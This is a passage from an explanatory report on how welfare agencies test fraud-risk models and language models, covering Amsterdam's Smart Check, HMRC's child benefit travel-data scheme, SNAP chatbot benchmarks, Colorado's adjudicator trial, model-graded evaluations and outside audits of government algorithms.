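Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would face the same number of needless investigations relative to its size. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this mainly measured the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because testers do not need to know the false negatives.

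### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Two of the measures are linked by the base rate, here the share of applicants in a group who are investigation-worthy:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Dividing the first by the second for each group shows that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones were not worth investigating, so the base rates were about 47% and 60%. Both are so far above 7% that the figures probably describe people whom staff had already picked out, not everyone who applied.

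If the city brought the false positive share down to 13.7% for both groups, the false positive rate would be 34% (13.7 ÷ 40.3) for non-Dutch applicants and still 26% for Dutch applicants. Among applicants not worth investigating, those who were non-Dutch would still be more likely to be investigated. If the city equalised the false positive rate instead, the false positive share would be higher for Dutch applicants, since more of them were not worth investigating. When base rates differ, both measures can be equal across groups only if the model makes no false positives.

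The other three measures can all be equal at once. If a model flags the same share of each group and wrongly flags the same share of each group, its false discovery rate will also be the same for each.

When base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates does not always widen the gap on another measure, although Lighthouse Reports writes that it does. Its own figures provide a counterexample. If the city had ignored a randomly chosen 22.5% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, the gap in false positive rates would have fallen from 18 percentage points to 8, and the gap in the share flagged from 18 points to about 7. The false positive shares would have been equal and the false discovery rates unchanged. The city would have had other reasons to reject this, since it means treating people differently because of their nationality and ignoring many correct flags.

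The conflict also depends on base rates that nobody measured well. If caseworkers were too quick to label non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, the true base rates might have been closer together than 47% and 60%.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else. It did the reverse among the remaining cases.

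Suppose investigators had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. If each of the 60 labelled non-Western applicants counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25 cases, the two groups each total about 50. For Western applicants the weights are reversed, with 1.25 for each of the 40 labelled and 0.83 for each of the other 60, so those groups also total about 50 each. The model is then trained on data in which nationality has no overall connection with the label.

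After the change, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. The Pulitzer Center also reports that in internal tests the new model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed extra scrutiny.

The city had tried to correct only the differences by nationality, and other groups did not benefit. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened this gap. The city told reporters that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women.

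Retraining produced a new model, which the city then tested in a live pilot. A second silent trial on applications from 2022 would have shown whether the correction also worked for people whose data had not influenced the decision to make it. It would also have let investigators check applications that the new model flagged but the old one had passed.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total. (The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the pilot as running from April to July.) One enforcement officer first checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee from another department made the decision.

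The model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them. A flagged application was hardly more likely to deserve investigation than one caseworkers had picked under the old procedure. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold for flagging applications was too low. One would expect this when a model is trained on data full of suspicious cases, and the threshold would have been easy to raise.

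The bias was harder to explain. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original model's pattern. Reweighting might have overcorrected, or the applicants might have changed since 2022.

Chance might also explain part of the gap. Suppose 800 men and 800 women apply, and the model wrongly flags 80 men and 98 women, or about 22% more women. Even if men and women were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time. The real uncertainty depends on the actual counts, but a pilot of 1,600 people is too small to establish whether a model is fair to several groups at once. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing because the city could not be sure that the model was not discriminating.

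The pilot also could not show whether Smart Check was better than caseworkers judging the same applications. Lighthouse Reports explain that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center instead describes a person reviewing each application at the same time. Both accounts could be partly true. According to the register, staff handled every application and could refer one for investigation even if the model had passed it. But they did this after the model had sorted the applications, so their decisions were not an independent second screening.

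The city could therefore compare the pilot only with earlier periods, when different people had applied. Randomly assigning half of the applications to the model and half to caseworkers would have allowed a fair comparison, though a small one. If caseworkers had flagged 7% of 800 applications, they would have produced 56 flags, and a hit rate of 50% would have had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

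In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped Smart Check. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told reporters that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, although the city did not treat it as one.

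### Britain's child benefit pilot

Amsterdam changed its model between the silent trial and the live pilot. The British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), ran a live pilot with encouraging results and then changed its procedure for using the data.

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the UK to qualify, but HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can keep paying parents who have moved abroad. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find these parents using passenger records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry.

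These records come mainly from details that airlines send before departure. They can include people who booked a flight but never boarded. The Home Office warned HMRC that it could not use the records alone to decide where someone lived.

For the pilot, HMRC drew a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 of them for reasons such as an enquiry already under way. Experienced staff then searched payroll records and removed another 527 who seemed to have kept a job in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 as soon as it opened an enquiry, and wrote to ask them for proof that they lived in the UK.

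The pilot ran from March to December 2024. HMRC judged 2,245 of the 3,656 claimants (61%) to be ineligible, a higher rate than the 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. HMRC estimated that a full programme would save £366 million over five years, and about £14 for every pound spent.

The 61% measures precision, and it is probably too high. HMRC ended the payments of anyone who did not reply, so it counted them as ineligible whether or not they had left the country. If 600 of the 2,245 had never replied and half of those were entitled to the money, the true figure would be 53%. HMRC could have estimated this error by looking for a few hundred of the non-responders in school or health records.

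HMRC could use the random sample to estimate how many cases a full programme would produce. If the sample was typical, the programme would find about 77,000 of the 6.9 million families ineligible in the same way, close to the 75,000 HMRC assumed. But HMRC investigated only the matches, so it could not calculate recall.

The pilot also interrupted payments to 1,411 eligible people. HMRC took the high share of ineligible claimants as support for suspending payments immediately, although the same result meant that nearly two in five suspensions were mistakes.

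### What changed at rollout

HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff for the rollout, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead, and believed they could not carry out the employment check. At a workshop in May 2025, officials moved that check from the start of the process to the end. As a result, people with a steady job in Britain lost their payments before anyone looked at their payroll records.

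The workshop also led to changes in the letter. For travel to most European countries, claimants now received 14 pages with more than 70 questions instead of the earlier six-page letter. HMRC did not test the new version.

The third change was unplanned. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout used data covering five years, and HMRC found out only after the rollout had begun. The Home Office matched about the same share of claimants as before, so the change did not show in the totals. Checking the dates in a few dozen matches would have revealed it. With the longer period, some parents came under suspicion for an absence that had ended before their child was born.

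A cross-government board had to approve the data sharing, and in June 2025 HMRC asked it to move the scheme into normal use. HMRC did not mention the changes its staff had agreed in May. The rules did not require it to, because the board oversaw the exchange of data, not HMRC's use of the results. The board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a rollout.

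The rollout began in August 2025 with a few hundred enquiries a week. By 17 August HMRC had opened 962. Claimants had a month to reply, so HMRC could have waited for that group's answers and reviewed them before opening more. Instead it opened 1,438 enquiries in the week of 15 September and 5,240 in the week of 20 October.

This affected many eligible families. If someone flew out of Belfast, returned through Dublin and crossed the land border, the records would show only the departure. The same happened to people who flew out and came home by ferry or train. HMRC realised by mid-October that something was wrong, yet it opened another 9,839 enquiries in the two weeks from 13 October. It stopped at the end of the month, after suspending payments to 23,794 claimants.

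HMRC then brought back a simpler employment check, which restored payments to 5,327 people by mid-November. HMRC also let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents.

### Why the published percentages differ

Reports on the scheme give the share of ineligible claimants as 61%, 54%, 40%, 39% and 38%. These percentages differ mainly because some include people removed by the employment check and others do not. The National Audit Office's figures from April 2026 make it possible to calculate the share both ways for each stage.

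| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the employment check | 527 | 5,327 |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 |
| Ineligible, as a share of all matches investigated | 54% | 38% |
| Ineligible, leaving out those removed by the employment check | 61% | 49% |

Comparing 61% with 38% would exaggerate the fall. The fair comparisons are 54% with 38%, and 61% with 49%.

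Moving the employment check caused much of the harm to families, but it cannot alone explain the fall from 54% to 38%. Both percentages include the people the check removed, at whatever point it removed them. HMRC attributes the fall to phone confirmation being easier than sending documents, and to the simpler employment check giving claimants the benefit of the doubt. The longer look-back could also have contributed by picking up people who had come home years before.

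If HMRC is right about the phone calls, the outcome depended partly on how much evidence it demanded. Some people who had left the country may have persuaded HMRC to keep paying them in 2025. Equally, some eligible people in the pilot may have lost their benefit because they could not produce the documents. To find out which error was more common, HMRC would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample from each group.

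The percentage found ineligible also changed as cases closed. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave a parliamentary committee monthly figures for the first rollout. Of the cases closed by the end of December 2025, 8% were found ineligible, but by the end of February the figure was 41%. HMRC first cleared people who had a job or replied quickly, and took longer to decide against those who sent nothing. By late July the figure had fallen to 39%, after some claimants successfully challenged the decision.

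Some of HMRC's early figures were also wrong. They included cases that HMRC never opened, and they put the number of claimants in Northern Ireland at 346 when it was about 800, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Marks later put the number at 826, of whom 744 were eligible. An average error rate can therefore look acceptable even when nine out of ten flags in one group are wrong.

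### HMRC's defence

HMRC accepts that it made mistakes but maintains that the scheme works. Marks points out that the scheme found about 9,300 people who had been overpaid and protected around £60 million. HMRC corrected the process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, apologised, and backdated payments to people who were eligible. It also told the National Audit Office that staff, not an automated system, made every decision to suspend or end a payment.

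Before the rollout, HMRC argued that investigating a small number of suspicious cases was less of a burden than asking every family to prove its eligibility regularly. This is a reasonable argument for using travel data, but a weaker one for suspending payments first, because HMRC could have sent the same letters while it kept paying.

HMRC also pointed to low numbers of complaints, and to compensation of only £3,200 for 51 people by April 2026. But the complaint figures covered all its child benefit checks, so they could easily miss a problem in one of them. People also had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation. Calls were a better warning, because in early October they started to rise relative to open enquiries. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from people in the first rollout. HMRC could not say how long eligible families had waited on average for their money.

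### The restart in 2026

HMRC started again in March 2026 with a limit of 50 new enquiries a week. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff phoned claimants to find out whether they understood the letter. HMRC restored the employment check to the start of the process. It added ferry and train journeys to the travel data and left out people who had gone from Northern Ireland to Ireland. Claimants kept their payments for at least a month while they gathered evidence, and then had another month before HMRC made a decision.

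In the second half of April HMRC raised the limit to 100 a week. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, which implies that the pace later rose well above 100 a week. It had closed about 650 of them and found almost half of those claimants ineligible. Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout and concludes that the scheme continues to find many ineligible claims. HMRC has since moved the scheme into normal operation.

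That comparison makes the new procedure look better at selecting cases than the figures support. The 39% includes people whom the employment check removed late, while the new procedure removes such people before an enquiry begins. Without them, the first rollout's figure would be about 50%, which is close to the new procedure's result. Also, only 16% of the new enquiries had closed, and HMRC's monthly figures show that early closures can be misleading. The final share could be much higher, because cases where people never reply now take longer to decide.

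The restart clearly protects eligible people better, since HMRC no longer stops their payments while it makes enquiries. It also reduces the number of cases, and Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million the government forecast. One proposal for making up the difference is for HMRC to look further back in the travel records, this time deliberately and with safeguards for absences that ended before the claim began. It could first run the longer search silently on the 200,000 people in the pilot sample, checking the extra matches against payroll and school records without writing to anyone.

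### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people with low incomes. The work is at an early stage, and the department says staff will make all the decisions.

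These Targeted Case Reviews check whether a claimant is receiving the right amount. *Targeted Case Review*, by the advice charity Welfare Benefits Unit, explains that a review can find overpayment, underpayment or possible fraud. The model is therefore used to find error in general, not only fraud. This distinction also matters for official statistics. In October a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The department replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. That answer would be consistent with using a model to select claims for review, after which staff may refer some of them for investigation.

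The department has experience with the kind of comparison that Amsterdam's system lost. It already uses a model to assess requests for early payments of Universal Credit, called advances. A ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* describes the model as about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk advances. This ratio is more useful than a hit rate alone, but its meaning depends on how the department chose the control group.

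For one of its fraud models, the DWP also gives caseworkers a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases without showing them the scores, according to *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, published by the legal campaign group Foxglove. This is good design, but it does not make a model fair. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, published by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that the department's own analyses of the advances model and several pilot tools found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and illness.

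The department could test the new model in the way suggested earlier for inspections, with reviewers who do not know whether the model, the existing method or a lottery selected each claim. The test would need enough cases to show whether the model is better. Suppose reviewers find errors in 30% of the model's selections and 25% of the existing method's. With 500 reviews of each, the margin of error on that difference of 5 percentage points would be 5.5 points either way, so the model might be no better. With 2,000 of each, the margin falls to 2.8 points. DWP has already carried out more than a million reviews, so it could set aside 2,000 of each for a test.

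## Testing language models used in benefit offices

The Dutch and British tools either picked out a case or left it alone, so a reviewer could judge whether each choice was right. A language model may write a letter, answer an applicant's question or draft questions for an employer, and several versions can be acceptable. One may be accurate but hard to follow while another is clear but incomplete, and experts can disagree about which is better. The tester therefore has to decide what counts as a good answer before scoring anything.

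### Questions with fixed answers

The simplest approach is to ask only questions that have a yes-or-no answer in law. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gave models the text of the rules and an applicant's details, and asked whether the applicant met a single requirement for UK citizenship. On the English-language requirement, which people can meet in several ways, every leading model tested was right every time. The smaller GPT-5-nano was right 48.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. But the test covered requirements one at a time and supplied the applicant's details in tidy data fields, which real applications seldom provide.

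Fixed questions can also show whether a model knows how rules differ between places. Texas limits the savings of all SNAP applicants, but most applicants in California face no such limit, according to test designer Dave Guarino, quoted in *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals* (Willison, 2025). Someone with $10,000 in the bank should therefore get a different answer in each state. Guarino's *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions* reports that he put a question about such savings to about 45 models and that newer ones did much better.

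A chatbot's test score depends partly on the format of the questions. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) wrote 770 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California, and two experts confirmed each answer. A chatbot built for caseworkers by the company Nava got 85% right. On 89 of the questions, the researchers also asked the chatbot for a free-text answer, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 76%. They think this was partly because open questions are ambiguous and invite irrelevant detail. Applicants don't ask multiple-choice questions, so the lower figure is the better guide to what they would experience.

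### Marking against a written rubric

Testers can mark free-text answers consistently by writing a rubric, a list of what a good answer should do. Georgetown University's Beeck Center has published the rubrics it used to score GPT-4o's answers about SNAP and Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Ponak's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes a 30-question SNAP pilot that also scores safety and tone. In the pilot, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small older model, averaged about 40% accuracy without access to policy documents.

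A larger test, Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), has 459 SNAP questions, and Vals AI publishes scores on 230 of them. Policy experts checked the rubrics, which average six or seven criteria per question. The model under test can search the web and ask follow-up questions, which another model answers as if it were the applicant. The score is the share of all criteria that the answers meet. The table shows some of the 50 models listed on 12 October 2026.

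| Model | Criteria met | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.9% | $3.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.9% | $7.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.6% | $5.95 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.8% | $2.79 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 68.9% | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5% | $8.85 |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.6% | $2.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.3% | $0.69 |

A newer version is not always better at this task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, so an office that upgrades its model needs to test the new version. Small differences may be due to chance. The 230 questions have about 1,470 criteria in total, which gives a margin of error of at least 2 percentage points.

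Changes to the test can affect scores more than the choice of model does. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53.1% without web search or follow-up questions in the version that Vals AI published in June, and 36.6% under the same conditions in the current version. Allowing follow-up questions raised the average score by about 7 points in the June version and by 24.5 points in the current one. An office should therefore compare only scores from the same version.

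The score also measures how many criteria the answers meet, not how many people would get a correct answer. The June summary interprets a score of 71.7% to mean that people get incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time, but an answer can miss a criterion by leaving something out. In a sample conversation, someone asks how long unspent food benefits stay on a card in Missouri after eligibility ends. States can remove the money either nine months after each deposit or after nine months without any use of the card. The model could not find out which rule Missouri applies. Its answer acknowledged this and advised spending each deposit within nine months, which is safe under both rules. The answer met three of the five criteria and missed the one that required Missouri's actual rule. It was probably more useful to the person asking than a score of 60% suggests.

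### What public tests leave out

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, reviewed 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. They looked for six features:

- tasks that depend on one another, as the steps of a real procedure do
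- realistic tasks and data
- tasks specific to public administration
- a measure of overall performance
- the cost of running the system
- fairness between groups of people

No benchmark had all six. The biggest gaps were in public-sector tasks and in measures other than overall performance. The researchers used a language model to help classify the papers, and experts validated the method.

Newer benchmarks include *MÖVE* (2026) for the German public sector and *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) for government use in Dutch. Vals AI's test uses realistic questions and reports costs, but Vals AI breaks down its published results by topic, stage of the claim and type of state administration, not by group of applicants. An office could therefore choose the highest-scoring model without learning whether it gives worse answers to, say, older people. Many agencies also run their own tests, but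 Ponak points out that they have no common format for comparing results.

### Colorado's trial

In a blind side-by-side comparison, reviewers see two drafts for the same case, without knowing who or what wrote them, and choose the one they would rather send. This method does not need a rubric. Magesh, Martin and colleagues used it in a randomised trial with Colorado's unemployment insurance agency (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026).

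When someone claims unemployment benefit, an adjudicator decides whether their reason for leaving their job qualifies them. If the worker and the employer give different accounts, the adjudicator sends them further questions, and the exchange can take weeks. The researchers built a tool that suggests topics to ask about and then drafts the questions for the adjudicator to edit. It used LLaMA-3 8B, a small model from 2024, because the claims data could not leave the agency's own systems. They trained it on past questions written by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced.

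Eight adjudicators each alternated between a week with the tool and a week without it. The researchers selected 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs and gave each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. This produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the agency's quality team and senior management then made 1,598 blind comparisons among these drafts, the questions the agency had originally sent, and drafts by the model alone.

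Reviewers preferred the model's drafts to the historical ones in 54% of 90 comparisons, preferred the historical ones in 31%, and had no preference in the rest. If reviewers had no real preference overall, a difference this large would still occur about one time in ten. The paper's claim that the model "significantly outperformed" the historical questions is therefore stronger than the result supports.

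Even with 750 pairs of drafts, the comparison showed no clear difference in quality between adjudicators with and without the tool. The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. Adjudicators who used it asked slightly more questions, an average of 4.3 compared with 3.8. A satisfaction survey alone would have supported buying the tool, because all eight adjudicators called it useful and said they would use it at least sometimes, and half thought it saved them time.

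### Why the old drafts were a poor comparison

Reviewers also preferred the drafts that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the historical ones, by 56% to 26% in 105 comparisons, so something other than the tool had improved the trial drafts. The eight adjudicators may have been more skilled than average. They also had no backlog and saw all the information about a claim on one screen. Knowing that colleagues would review their work may have made them more careful (the Hawthorne effect).

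The model's drafts had a 23-point lead over the old ones, but drafts that adjudicators wrote without the model had a 30-point lead over the same kind of old drafts, and reviewers preferred the unaided drafts to the model's in direct comparisons. If the agency had compared the model's drafts only with the old ones, it might have credited the model with the 23-point lead. A before-and-after comparison combines the effect of the tool with the effects of a selected team, a new screen and extra attention. Colorado could separate the tool's effect from the others only because the same people also wrote some drafts without the tool, in the same conditions.

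The favourable conditions may also have hidden a benefit. Magesh and colleagues argue that the tool would probably help more during a surge in claims, when agencies hire inexperienced staff and everyone is rushed. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The agency could do so by randomly assigning claims to staff with and without the tool during a busy period.

Eight people are too few to represent the whole agency, especially since interest, availability and managers' preferences influenced who took part. The strongest sign of a benefit came from two of them, who said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with the tool to those they wrote without it. The tool might therefore help weaker adjudicators catch up, but two people are too few to establish this without another trial. Alternating weeks with and without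 the tool could also have reduced the measured effect, if adjudicators learned from the tool one week and used the same ideas the next.

A current model might well do better than one from 2024, and agencies that must keep data on their own machines now have stronger open models to choose from. But the trial measured only whether reviewers liked the questions. As in a silent trial, the questions were never sent to claimants, so nobody knows what they would have replied or whether the questions reviewers preferred would have led to more correct decisions.

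### What staff do with wrong suggestions

Gosciak and colleagues tested whether caseworkers catch a chatbot's mistakes. The 125 caseworkers in the study came from non-profit groups in Los Angeles and help people apply for benefits, but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult questions about SNAP. The researchers prepared correct and incorrect chatbot suggestions in advance, so they could control how often each caseworker saw a wrong one.

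Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those whose suggestions were 96% to 100% accurate scored 27 percentage points higher, while those whose suggestions were 53% to 73% accurate scored only 8 points higher. Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04).

The harm from a wrong suggestion depended on the question. The researchers looked separately at 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen incorrect suggestions.

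| | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Incorrect suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Hard questions | 22% | 68% | 13% |

These figures imply that a chatbot must be right about 81% of the time on easy questions to help more than it harms, but only about 17% of the time on hard ones. The 81% figure is uncertain because only four of the questions were easy. Still, an office should report accuracy separately for routine questions, where trusting the chatbot can lower staff accuracy more. The office also cannot predict from a model's score how well staff will do with it. Caseworkers did not always follow the chatbot's advice, so they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when every suggestion was correct.

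### Using one model to grade another

Experts cannot mark every answer in a large test. Vals AI's table required more than 70,000 judgements, because it compares 50 models on about 1,470 criteria each. Vals AI uses Claude Opus 4.7 to make these judgements, guided by the expert rubric.

To check this grader, Vals AI compared its marks with experts' marks on 124 criteria, using 20 answers by one model, GPT-5.5. The grader and the experts agreed on 100 of the criteria, or 80.6%. The grader wrongly failed 15 and wrongly passed 7. (The published breakdown does not account for the other two.)

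These errors distort the scores. The grader passed only 67 of the 82 criteria that the experts passed, so a model that gave perfect answers would score about 82%. It also passed 7 of the 40 that the experts failed, so a model that met no criteria would score about 18%. The correction for imperfect reviewers, described earlier for case files, would raise Claude Opus 5's score from 77% to about 93%. That figure is rough, because 82 criteria are too few to measure the grader well. The share of criteria it passes, among those experts would pass, could be 89%, which would make the corrected score 83%. The calculation also assumes that the grader makes the same errors on every model's answers, but a check based only on GPT-5.5 cannot show whether a Claude grader is more lenient towards other Claude models.

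A benefit office that wants to use a model to grade a tool's answers should calibrate the grader on the office's own cases. It can draw a few hundred of the tool's real answers at random and have experts mark them without seeing the grader's verdicts. Two experts should mark some of the same answers, because a grader that agrees with one expert 81% of the time may agree about as often as a second expert would. The office can then use prediction-powered inference to correct the grader's average over all the answers. It has to repeat the calibration whenever it changes the tool, the grader or the rubric.

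Adding more graders does not necessarily help. Vals AI tried four, and they agreed with the experts on 98 to 100 of the 124 criteria, with similar numbers of wrong passes and wrong fails. If three graders are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. In the second case the graders always agree, which can make their verdicts look more reliable than they are.

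A chatbot and its grader are likely to make the same mistake when a rule has changed. Ponak notes that a recent US law applies a time limit on SNAP to some adults without work through age 64. If both the chatbot and the grader learned the old age limit, the grader would mark the wrong answer correct. An up-to-date expert rubric would catch the error only if it included the age limit.

### The No-Data Algorithm

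*Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025) proposes a way to test a grader without human-marked cases. Its "No-Data Algorithm" sets the grader random challenges. The idea comes from cryptography, where one party can prove that it knows a secret without revealing it.

Suppose an office wants a model to grade refusal letters using a rubric with two criteria: whether the letter gives the reason for the refusal and whether it gives the deadline for appeal.

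1. The grader reads a letter and gives its verdict.
2. It then produces a second letter that should get the same result on every criterion.
3. A checker chooses one of two challenges at random. It either compares the two letters' results on the whole rubric, or checks that each part of the first letter that matters for a criterion has a counterpart in the second.
4. The grader repeats this for several rounds with the same letter, and fails if it loses any of them.

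The main result is the success rate, the share of letters for which the grader passes every round. De Wynter proves that a grader that cannot judge a letter has a (1/4)^*r* chance of passing all *r* rounds. For three rounds, that is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

The proof assumes that such a grader can prepare for at most one of the two challenges. The probability is a quarter rather than a half only if the grader also fails the challenge it prepared for half of the time. The checker must apply the criteria correctly too, which is easy for a program that counts digits but not for a language model that reads benefit letters.

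The guarantee also defines the correct answer as whatever follows from the rubric and a fixed rule for combining its criteria. It does not cover whether the rubric matches the law, and De Wynter warns that the method is only as valid as the rubric. If the Dutch benefits office had used a rubric that required full repayment for a missing signature, a grader that applied it faithfully would have passed.

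Even within those limits, a high success rate does not mean that the verdicts are accurate. In one experiment with strings of ones and zeros, a simple model called a decision tree passed the challenges for every string in the set it had trained for, but labelled only 62% of those strings correctly. Guessing would have got about half right. The algorithm is therefore better suited to ruling out very poor graders before an office pays experts to check promising ones.

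### Languages and rules with few written sources

De Wynter also tried the algorithm on West Frisian, a language with about half a million speakers and very little labelled data. Professional translators produced 1,015 pairs of prompts and chatbot responses, and four native speakers marked them. As the grader, GPT-4.1 agreed with the native speakers' overall verdict on 76% of the test cases and passed the algorithm's challenges on 86% to 88%.

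The algorithm did detect a lack of competence. A smaller model that was not proficient in West Frisian passed in only about 35% of cases, and GPT-4.1 passed in about 1% when the task was designed so that it would not know how to judge the responses. But an office that saw only the figure of about 87% would not have known that the grader misjudged one response in four. De Wynter had also used human-marked cases to choose the instructions for the models, so even this demonstration needed some reference answers.

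GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which wrote the original responses, are old models, and newer ones may handle West Frisian better. An office would need speakers of the language to check. It should calibrate the grader separately in each language it serves, because good results in English are weak evidence of how the grader will perform in a language the model has read far less. With 200 marked answers and an agreement rate of 76%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious problem.

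Local rules cause similar trouble even in English. Vals AI found that models struggled when the answer depended on the procedures of a state, county or local office, many of them unpublished. Missouri keeps its internal policy memos behind a password, so web search could not have settled the question about unspent benefits. The state's own staff could use the relevant memo to write the reference answer in a few minutes, and could give a chatbot the same memo.

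Access to official documents reduces errors. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tested nine models on preparing US tax returns. Access to tax authority documents raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 7.3 percentage points. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, still scored only 64% on the main measure.

Stronger models will make fewer errors in interpreting rules and generate better follow-up questions, but they will not supply the missing reference answers. If a claimant's wages are not in the documents on file, a stronger model grading the tool will miss them too, and someone will still have to get the payroll record.

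## Audits by outsiders with limited access to data

What an algorithm audit can establish depends largely on the auditor's access to data. An agency testing its own tool can open any file it holds, but a national audit office, university or newsroom can see only what the law or the agency allows, and privacy rules often block access to individual claims.

| What the auditor sees | What this can establish | What remains unknown | Example |
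|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and controls | Whether the agency tests and supervises the tool | Whether the tool's output is right | Nine Dutch algorithms |
| The model | How each trait changes a score | How often flags are wrong | Rotterdam |
| Totals from the agency | Error rates by group, if the agency has outcomes | Whether the totals are correct | Amsterdam, Dutch student grants |
| Case records | Error rates that the auditor calculates | Why the rates differ, if the model is secret | Sweden |

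### Documents and controls

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national spending watchdog, examined nine Dutch government algorithms and found that three met all the basic requirements for responsible use (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The court had drawn up the requirements itself because the government had none. Of the three algorithms that passed, one decides whether people are medically fit to drive, one checks benefit payments, and one matches traffic fines to number plates.

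Most of the failures concerned supervision. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The identity-documents office had outsourced an algorithm that judges passport photos and could not itself check that the judgements were correct. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias.

*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that six of the nine algorithms failed. The audit could find that a test was missing but not what the test would have shown, so the police system, which had not been tested for bias, may or may not be biased. The driving-fitness system passed, which means that the licensing body controls it properly, not that it refuses the right drivers. To find that out, doctors would have to re-examine a random sample of applicants. The Netherlands Court of Audit chose the nine algorithms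 through a risk analysis, so the six failures can't be used to estimate the failure rate across the whole government.

The minister responsible for digitisation promised to work on the faults. The court found the replies of the police and the migration service worrying because they seemed to conflict with that promise. It also warned that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

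Two years later the court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that about half had no proper risk assessment and only 5% were in the public register. The court did not re-examine the nine for this wider count, so it does not show whether the six improved.

### Rotterdam's model

A list of a model's inputs can help outside auditors decide what to investigate. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that Rotterdam could have identified the biases in its welfare-fraud model before launch by examining the inputs, which included language courses, household composition and past partners. But a list does not show how much each input affects the score. Rotterdam's list included whether someone was single, for example, but this turned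 out to have little effect.
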